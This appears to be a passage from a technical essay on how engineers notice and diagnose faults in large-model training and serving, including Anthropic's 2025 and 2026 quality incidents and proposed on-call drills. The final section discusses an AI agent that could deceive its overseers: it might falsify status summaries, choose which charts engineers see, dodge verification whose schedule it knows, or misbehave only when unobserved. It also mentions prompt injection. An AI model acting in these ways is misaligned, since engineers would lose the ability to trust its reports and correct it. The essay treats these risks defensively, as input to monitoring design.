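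ByteDance's last resort is to repeat a small version of the job on different groups of machines. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, the software first makes six groups of four consecutive numbers. If the group 12 to 15 gives a wrong result, it regroups the machines by their remainder after division by six. If the group 1, 7, 13 and 19 then fails, machine 13 is the only one in both failed groups. The method depends on the fault appearing in both rounds, but some defects show up only at certain temperatures or loads.

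At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from invalid numbers or silent corruption to seven machines. Each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The average of about five interruptions per machine suggests that restarts kept putting the same defective hardware back to work. Someone who looked at each restart separately would have missed this pattern, because each one looked like a successful recovery.

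Comparing machines is much easier if the same calculation always gives exactly the same result. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) lists strict repeatability as a requirement, partly to detect failures. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues propose comparing two runs bit by bit, because the loss combines so many operations that an error in one hardly shows.

### Slow machines

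In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance. They used records of each operation to simulate how fast each job would have run if no part had lagged behind. By this measure, 42.5 per cent of the jobs were at least 10 per cent slower than they could have been.

Most steps within a slow job were slow by a similar amount, so a chart of the job's speed would be nearly flat. To notice the problem, an engineer would need a mental model that includes how fast the job should run, which the chart does not show. Even a visible dip can be normal. During Llama 3's training, Meta's engineers saw speed vary by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day because the chips slowed down in the midday heat.

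Slow jobs in this study usually had a less obvious cause than a bad machine. Often the software had divided the work unevenly, some chips had received longer texts than others, or programs had paused to clear unused memory. Replacing a machine would fix none of these. But hardware does matter in some clusters. *MCCL* (2026) cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average, and faulty hardware can slow a job for much longer. ByteDance's engineers once traced a slowdown to Nvidia's diagnostic program, which had undone a setting that kept the chips' speed constant.

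Operators of the South Korean cluster could not see how fast each step ran, so they noticed slow machines only by comparing one session with another. They then gave suspect machines small jobs to keep them out of large ones. Three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of all exclusions, but operators excluded machines on suspicion, so the exclusions do not prove that those machines were defective.

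Meta's tool finds the slow chip by looking for the one that spends the least time in each exchange. Chips that finish early have to wait for the others, while the slowest chip joins last and hardly waits at all. On a chart of communication time, the slowest chip therefore looks like the best performer. In tests with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures that stopped the job completely, the tool identified the right machine 97.8 per cent of the time. Salpekar and colleagues don't give a similar figure for jobs that only slowed down.

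### Numerical errors and faulty data

Healthy chips can also produce wrong results. To save time and memory, they often store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, a program that adds a thousand ones in sequence never gets past 256. Meta's engineers avoided this kind of error by adding up the changes to Llama 3's parameters in a more precise format. They found several numerical problems by dividing the same training among chips in different ways and comparing the training loss.

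Training software can make calculation errors without alerting its operators. *TTrace* (2025) describes a checking tool that detected 11 known silent bugs in two widely used training programs, and three new ones that Nvidia confirmed. Some of the bugs caused calculations to use outdated or wrongly scaled numbers.

If an error grows until the software can't represent the result, the software records it as NaN ("not a number"). The NaN shows that something is wrong, but the cause could be bad data, faulty code or a defective chip. ByteDance's system took 71 minutes on average to resolve these cases, compared with ten seconds for a GPU that had become unavailable.

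Data loading can fail even more quietly. If a program shuffles pictures and their labels separately, a picture of a cat may arrive with the label "lorry", even though the files are intact and on time and the chips are busy. Several loading programs that start from the same random number may also all pick the same examples. *torchtest2* (2026) considers both kinds of bug while testing a program that checks models before training. The program could not detect 15 of the 18 silent errors in one public collection, mostly because they lay in the code or systems around the model.

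A check during training has a better chance of catching a hidden error. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) describes TrainCheck, a tool that infers rules that should hold during training, and looks for violations. For example, a rule might be that two copies of the same parameter remain equal. Such a tool can detect a violation, but an engineer still has to work out the cause and whether the partly trained model is usable.

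Small tests can miss problems that appear only at full scale. On the South Korean cluster, storage became a bottleneck with 60 machines but not with two to four. Five organisations had to combine their measurements to find the cause.

### How companies serve a finished model

After training, the company copies the model to many servers. A load balancer sends each request to one server. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), the software picks one token, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A large model may occupy tens of chips, and the company may run it on several kinds of hardware, each with its own software.

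Requests can succeed technically and still produce bad answers. In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 silent errors from two popular programs for serving models and analysed the 70 that developers had resolved. In one case, a model's score on a standard test fell by nearly 30 per cent without warning. In their example, the faulty version calculated the total for a sandwich order as $100 instead of $29, in steps that sounded just as confident. Developers spent months following wrong explanations before they found the bug.

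Their tool compares the fast serving program with a slower reference version, one component at a time. The two never match exactly because both round their numbers, so it calculates a ratio:

R = (distance of the fast version from a precise calculation) / (distance of the reference version from the same calculation)

R is the fast version's error divided by the reference version's error. Suppose the reference is off by 0.02 because of rounding. If the fast version is off by 0.03, R is 1.5 and rounding is probably the cause. If it is off by 0.9, R is 45 and the component is a likely cause. The tool identified the cause in 80 per cent of the test cases at the first attempt. It needs a correct reference version, which a company may not have for its newest model.

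### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

In August and September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of answers from Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Claude runs on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the faults:

| Fault | Began | What went wrong | What users could see | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts | Poor answers, often throughout a conversation | From 4 September |
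| Corrupted output | 25 August | A wrong setting on TPU servers made very unlikely tokens probable | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler | 25 or 26 August | A shortcut for finding the most probable token sometimes lost it | A good answer to one request and a bad answer to the same request later | 4 and 12 September |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic's engineers could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a million requests a day normally lead to 1,000 complaints, and a bad answer is ten times as likely to cause one. The routing fault at first affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, which would raise the total to only 1,072. On 29 August, a routine change to the load balancer sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31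 August, the fault affected 16 per cent of requests. If that rate lasted all day, there would be 2,440 complaints.

The complaints also contradicted one another, because the load balancer tended to keep sending a user's requests to the same server. Suppose 1,000 people send 50 requests each and 0.8 per cent of the requests, or 400, go to the wrong servers. If those 400 were spread at random, several hundred people would get one or two poor answers each. If each person stays with one server, eight people get 50 poor answers each and the other 992 get none, so the two groups would give conflicting but accurate reports.

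Anthropic's evaluations, which mostly consist of questions with known answers, did not detect the problem. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and another was noise. Suppose Claude answers 80 per cent of questions correctly when they are routed correctly and 50 per cent when they are misrouted. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, the score falls by 0.24 percentage points, and an evaluation would need about 218,000 questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. With 16 per cent misrouted, the score falls by 4.8 points and about 540 questions would be enough. But the questions have to go through the same load balancer as customers' requests, because an evaluation sent directly to a correctly configured server can't detect a routing fault.

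Privacy rules also made the investigation harder by limiting when engineers could read users' conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. These limits are good for users, but they meant that engineers knew people were unhappy and could not always see the answers those people had received.

The compiler fault's history went back to December 2024, when engineers discovered that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. In August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been masking a deeper bug, which then began to affect answers. This bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and turning on debugging tools to look for it could make it disappear.

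### The difficulties by level of awareness

Endsley's three levels separate problems that called for different remedies:

| Level | Difficulty | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Misrouted requests returned ordinary-looking answers, and evaluations did not register the change | Frequent evaluations through the customers' own route, with separate results for each type of server |
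| Comprehension | Three faults with different symptoms looked like one random decline, and engineers did not connect the complaints of 29 August with the load balancer | Complaints sorted by model, hardware and date, next to a list of recent changes |
| Projection | Engineers did not foresee that a routine change would spread the routing fault, or that removing a workaround would expose another bug | A note of what each workaround protects against, and a gradual rollout with a test of answer quality |

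The failure of comprehension seems to have done the most harm. By late August the engineers knew that something was wrong, but their evidence was mixed and pointed to no single cause. An explanation that fits one fault will look wrong when tested against complaints about all three. Cloudflare's engineers had the opposite problem during their outage, when they mistook two unrelated failures for evidence of one attack.

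The engineers could hardly have predicted what the load balancer change would do, because they did not yet know about the routing fault. Their failure of projection there followed from a failure of perception. When they removed the workaround, however, they knew it existed but misunderstood what it did.

Anthropic's public status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), declared it resolved on 17 September, but the postmortem said that the routing fix was still being rolled out on Amazon's cloud service. At most 0.18 per cent of requests there had gone to the wrong servers, but a customer who read only the status page would have been slightly misinformed.

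### A similar case in 2026

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of its live systems. In spring 2026, users again reported that Claude had become worse, this time mainly in Claude Code, a program that writes and edits software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces these complaints to three separate changes in the products built around the model; the serving infrastructure was unaffected.

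| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug deleted reasoning at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repeated itself |
| An instruction to write shorter answers | 16 to 20 April | Worse code, and a 3 per cent drop in one evaluation |

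The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Evaluations and Anthropic's own use of the program did not reproduce the problems at first. Another program had removed information from requests before they reached the servers. The servers processed those requests correctly, so better server monitoring would not have helped.

Anthropic deliberately reduced the program's reasoning after tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and it told users about the change. Its engineers had perceived the effect but misjudged how much it would matter to users.

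The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a short test would miss it. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

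Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had related code from other parts of the system, while the older Opus 4.6 did not find it. The reviewers already knew that the code contained a bug, so the test doesn't show how many false warnings Opus 4.7 would raise on ordinary changes.

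## Which of these methods can be used to oversee machine-learning infrastructure?

Anthropic's engineers took weeks to understand faults that their evaluations had missed. Measuring what engineers know at each stage of such an investigation might show where it goes wrong, but no published study appears to have measured the situation awareness (SA) of people who run machine-learning infrastructure.

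The closest work describes operators' tools or engineers' jobs. *Supercomputer 3D Digital Twin for User Focused Real-Time Monitoring* (Bergeron, Hubbell and colleagues, 2024) presents a game-like model of the supercomputers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Operators can see which user is overloading the system and replay the past several hours. The designers write that they believe these features have "markedly increased" awareness, but this is an impression, not a test result. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 18 machine-learning engineers about how they work.

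Little evidence supports even the tools built to monitor machine-learning systems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, of which 78 presented a monitoring approach or tool. Forty-five of these had no formal evaluation, and only nine were evaluated in a live system.

Four methods from security and reliability work could help fill the gap. Each has some support from other settings, but nobody has tested the adaptations suggested below on these engineers.

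### Deriving information needs from goals

The interview procedure of goal-directed task analysis can stay the same, but the list of information requirements it produces has to be new. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) made a useful start by asking 37 practitioners in seven focus groups to talk through past incidents. Six groups recorded statistics about their models' predictions, but only two had a map of how data reached the model. The researchers also noted what information practitioners needed but did not record.

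Their participants worked in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. An engineer who trains a large language model needs other facts, such as which checkpoints are sound, and must decide, for example, whether to return a run to an earlier checkpoint after the loss jumps. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an openly documented language model, reports flagging a jump when the loss was more than five units above its recent level, on a scale that allows for normal variation. The run was returned to an earlier checkpoint only when a jump was wide and looked "malignant". The engineer therefore has to perceive how large and how long the jump is, judge whether it is harmless, and predict whether the loss will recover by itself. Most of the jumps came in the first 40 per cent of training, so the same jump may deserve more attention later in a run.

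The analysis also has to cover more than one team. Naveed and colleagues divided a machine-learning system into five layers, from data preparation to the business that uses the results, and found no source that described monitoring all five. An infrastructure engineer may want to keep the chips busy, while a researcher wants to discard a day of doubtful training. An analyst who interviewed only one of them would miss this conflict.

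### Calculating the burden of false alarms

Bayes' rule works the same way for training as for attacks, but engineers have to decide what counts as one event, such as a whole run, a single step or one column of data.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether monitors could pick out 100 training runs that later failed from 200 healthy ones. When they allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor caught 41 per cent of the failures. It was a statistical model that used only the shape of the curve. Language models that also had the run's settings and code caught 36 per cent. The value of an alarm from the better monitor depends heavily on how often runs fail:

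| Runs that fail | Failures caught per 100 runs | False alarms per 100 runs | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (as in the test) | 13.7 | 13.3 | 51% |
| 10% | 4.1 | 18.0 | 19% |
| 2% | 0.8 | 19.6 | 4% |

A false alarm in a SOC costs an analyst a few minutes. Here it may also stop a healthy run.

When an alarm concerns a single training step, the best response may be automatic. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for silent data corruption. In tests on small models with deliberately planted faults, it caught 63 to 71 per cent of the faults and raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. If a step takes ten seconds, that is about five false alarms a day. If real corruption occurs once every ten days, only about one in 80 alarms sent to an engineer would be real. TrainSDC instead repeats the flagged step automatically, which would take less than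 a minute a day at this rate.

An engineer could then receive an alert only when the same machine triggers two alarms within a week. On a cluster of 1,000 machines, five false alarms a day spread at random would produce fewer than one such alert a week. This assumes that the false alarm rate stays the same on a large cluster. The rate could well be higher, since one false alarm in 1,628 steps is compatible with a true rate of about one in 300.

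The engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) often placed alerts on every data column that entered or left a model, and described alert fatigue during on-call shifts of 7 or 14 days. If a model has 200 columns and the check on each one gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of days, the engineer has an 87 per cent chance of at least one false alarm on any given day.

### Recording what responders believed

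Google already has software that produces part of the record needed to study what responders believed during an incident. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a system that uses chat messages, incident notes and typed commands to reconstruct a timeline of what responders did and which explanations they considered. Google uses these timelines to train and test AI agents and to improve its instructions for responders, but researchers could also use them to study situation awareness.

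The system misses any belief that nobody wrote down, and it may guess others wrongly. If an engineer restarts a machine, a language model might infer that she suspected the hardware, although she may only have wanted to rule it out. A simple remedy would be to automatically ask each responder in the incident channel every half hour for the most likely cause and how sure they are. If AI agents are also working on the incident, the record has to keep their explanations separate from the engineers'.

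A security incident usually has a first alert, but a model may get worse for weeks before anyone opens an incident channel, so the record for slow faults needs to start earlier. Engineers could write down what they expect whenever they approve a change. If Anthropic's engineers had done this when they removed the workaround for dropped tokens, they would have recorded that they expected no more dropped tokens, and somebody could have checked.

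### Reliability drills as tests of awareness

Some reliability teams already run exercises that resemble an awareness test. Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* describes a weekly role-playing game that lasts 30 to 60 minutes. A game master announces an alert, two engineers say what they would check, and the game master tells them what they would see. It would be easy to pause the game for awareness questions, since there is no simulator to stop. But the game master sometimes steers the engineers away from a false lead, so the questions should come before any hint, while the answers still reflect what the engineers worked out alone.

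Google's search engineers run a quarterly exercise in which they slowly damage a cluster. Before each step, the organisers ask participants to predict how the system will react and why, and afterwards they compare the predictions with what happened. This is close to a test of projection. To make it a measure, each participant would have to write down a prediction before hearing anyone else's, and the organisers would have to keep the answers.

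Larger drills find problems that no questionnaire would. Google began its Disaster Recovery Testing programme in 2006 with role-playing, according to *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes how the programme grew into company-wide tests that deliberately exclude key experts. In the first drill of the emergency communications plan, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it, and the organisers discovered that the line could hold only 40. A questionnaire would have missed this limit unless its writer already knew about it.

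These tests occupy hundreds of staff for several days and have caused accidental outages. A team that trains models would do better to start with a copy of a small training run. It could also score the status updates people already write during a drill. Green and colleagues suggest similar scoring for military tests, based on how many of the known facts people report, how many they report correctly, and how long they take. They describe the idea as preliminary.

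### A worked drill

This proposed drill uses invented numbers. An engineer is on call for a small training run that completes a step every ten seconds and saves a checkpoint every half hour. At 10:20 the organisers make machine 7 return slightly wrong results. An automatic check records a mismatch immediately but sends no alert. The loss jumps at 10:50. At 11:10 the organisers pause the run, blank the engineer's screens and ask her six questions.

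| Level | Question | True answer | Source of the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | When did the loss jump? | 10:50 | Training log |
| Perception | Which machines, if any, have failed a check since 10:00? | Machine 7 | Log of the automatic check |
| Comprehension | Is the cause most likely data, code, hardware or normal variation? | Hardware | Organisers' record of the planted fault |
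| Comprehension | What is the latest checkpoint that the fault cannot have affected? | 10:00 | Organisers' record and the list of checkpoints |
| Projection | If nobody acts, will the loss be back at its 10:00 level by noon? | No | Copies of the run that the organisers left alone beforehand |
| Projection | If the run went back to the 9:30 checkpoint now, when would it regain its present step? | 12:55 | A timed rehearsal, including a five-minute restart |

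The checkpoint question probably matters most. An engineer who looked only at the loss would choose the 10:30 checkpoint, because the loss jumped after it was saved. The run would then resume with damaged parameters. The last question mentions 9:30 to avoid giving away the right checkpoint.

The organisers can find the answer to the noon question by copying the run and seeing what happens, whereas security researchers have to take the intruder's next move from a script. The organisers should make several copies and drop the question if the results differ. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs that differed by a described change to the code, but no monitor could reliably predict failures. People may differ from language models, but these results suggest that it is more reasonable to ask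 them about the effects of a fault already under way than about one that has left no sign yet.

Each right answer earns one mark. The organisers might accept answers within five minutes for the time of the jump and within ten for the recovery time. They should report each level separately and ask how sure she is, since someone who guessed the cause and the noon question at random would earn 0.75 marks on average.

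### How many drills?

Answers from the same drill tend to be right or wrong together. An engineer who misses the failed check will probably also get the cause and the checkpoint wrong. The number of drills needed is roughly:

drills = [1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

Here p is the expected share of right answers, w is the acceptable margin of error, m is the number of questions in a drill, and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same drill. With p = 0.75, w = 0.10 and m = 6, a team needs 12 drills if the answers are independent, 24 if ρ is 0.2, and 42 if ρ is 0.5. The team could estimate ρ from its first ten or so drills.

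For a team of eight and a correlation of 0.2, the numbers are:

| What the team wants to know, to within ten percentage points | Drills |
|---|---|
| The team's average score | 24, or three per engineer |
| One engineer's score | 24 with that engineer |
| One engineer's score at a single level | 44 with that engineer |
| Every engineer's score | 192 |
| The difference in the team's average between two dashboards | 96, or 48 with each |

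At one drill a week, the team could estimate its average score in under six months. Estimating a score for every engineer would take nearly four years, and by then the software and half the team might have changed. Drills are therefore a reasonable way to find out what a team tends to miss, but they are too slow for deciding who is ready to be on call.

All 24 drills need different faults, or people will remember the answers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open language models, could supply some of these faults. It counts the jumps in loss and the returns to earlier checkpoints in each run, and distinguishes the path that led to the final model from the branches the team abandoned. The organisers would have to continue training an abandoned branch to learn whether its loss would have recovered.

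Language models could reduce the number of staff needed to run a drill. In *EduSOC* (2026), a simulated SOC for students, they play colleagues with limited knowledge. The network specialist, for example, can discuss unusual connections but cannot confirm who owns an account. Models could similarly play a storage engineer and a hardware supplier in a training drill. The organisers should check the transcripts, because a model that reveals the cause or invents a symptom would make the score unreliable.

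### What drills leave out

The organisers of an exercise know the true answers because they planted the fault. In a live system, it may be impossible to tell that day whether the model has got worse. Leest and colleagues report that teams often lack timely information about whether predictions were right, and that a system's own actions can hide this information. For example, a program that recommends articles collects no data on how readers would have responded to the ones it did not show. An engineer can still record her judgement on the day, and the team can score it weeks later if evidence arrives.

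Harm that builds over days is also hard to rehearse in an hour. An exercise that showed a day's charts every minute would remove the forgetting, the handovers and the other work that make slow changes hard to notice. If data drift for three weeks and each shift lasts one week, the second and third engineers may mistake values that have already changed for normal ones. It would be better to plant a slow fault in a test copy of the system and ask the engineers the same few questions at every handover.

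There are also few experts to test. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a field study of an AI agent with eight engineers. They took week-long turns on call during two eight-week phases, so each would have been on call about once per phase. Results from eight engineers can be enough to learn about their own team, but they are weaker evidence about engineers elsewhere. If engineers' true scores typically differ from the average by 15 percentage points, an average from eight of them has a margin of error of about 13 points, even if the drills measure each person perfectly.

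A good drill score applies only to the kinds of fault that somebody thought to rehearse. Google accepts that no number of hypothetical exercises will fully prepare an engineer to be on call, and its disaster testers warn that a test system may have different settings from the live one. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that, in training on up to 4,096 GPUs, problems with storage and communication between chips had a greater effect as runs became larger and longer. A drill on eight machines would probably not reproduce them. A team could base a few drills on unfamiliar faults from other companies' postmortems and see how far its score falls.

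### When somebody may be deceiving the engineer

Security methods are designed for opponents who hide, but a defective chip involves no opponent. An engineer can therefore tell everyone about a suspected fault and act at once, whereas a security analyst may first want to watch an intruder quietly. The engineer can also base predictions on how the system works, without guessing anyone's intentions, and past failure rates are a fair guide to next month's if the hardware and software stay similar. The engineer should still save the logs before restarting anything, since a restart can destroy evidence of an accident as easily as that of an attack.

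The security assumptions apply again if an attacker could tamper with the training, or if an AI agent with access to the cluster may be untrustworthy. For example, suppose software repeats every hundredth step on a second machine and compares the results. A fault that corrupts 300 steps at random has a 95 per cent chance of affecting at least one of the repeated steps (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), but an attacker who knows the schedule can avoid them all. Choosing the repeated steps at random and keeping the choice secret would restore the 95 per cent chance.

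Logs also become less reliable as evidence when an agent manages the run, because it might restart jobs, write the status summary and choose which charts the engineer sees. The engineer then needs at least one source that the agent cannot change. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn of poisoned data and of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent processes. They want each agent to have its own identity and a complete, unalterable record of its actions. Google also keeps the agents' written reasoning, but this is weaker evidence than the record of actions because the agent writes it.

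The worked drill could include this danger by having the agent's summary falsely state that every machine had passed its checks. The organisers would then ask the engineer which machines had failed and how she knew. If she had relied on the summary, she would get the perception question wrong even after reading the summary carefully.

The false-alarm calculation would also need a different base rate. A team can estimate how often chips fail from last year's records, but those records would contain few cases of misbehaviour by an agent that misbehaves only when it expects nobody to check. The team could still plant acts of sabotage and measure how many its engineers catch, but it would have to use judgement to estimate the probability of a real one.
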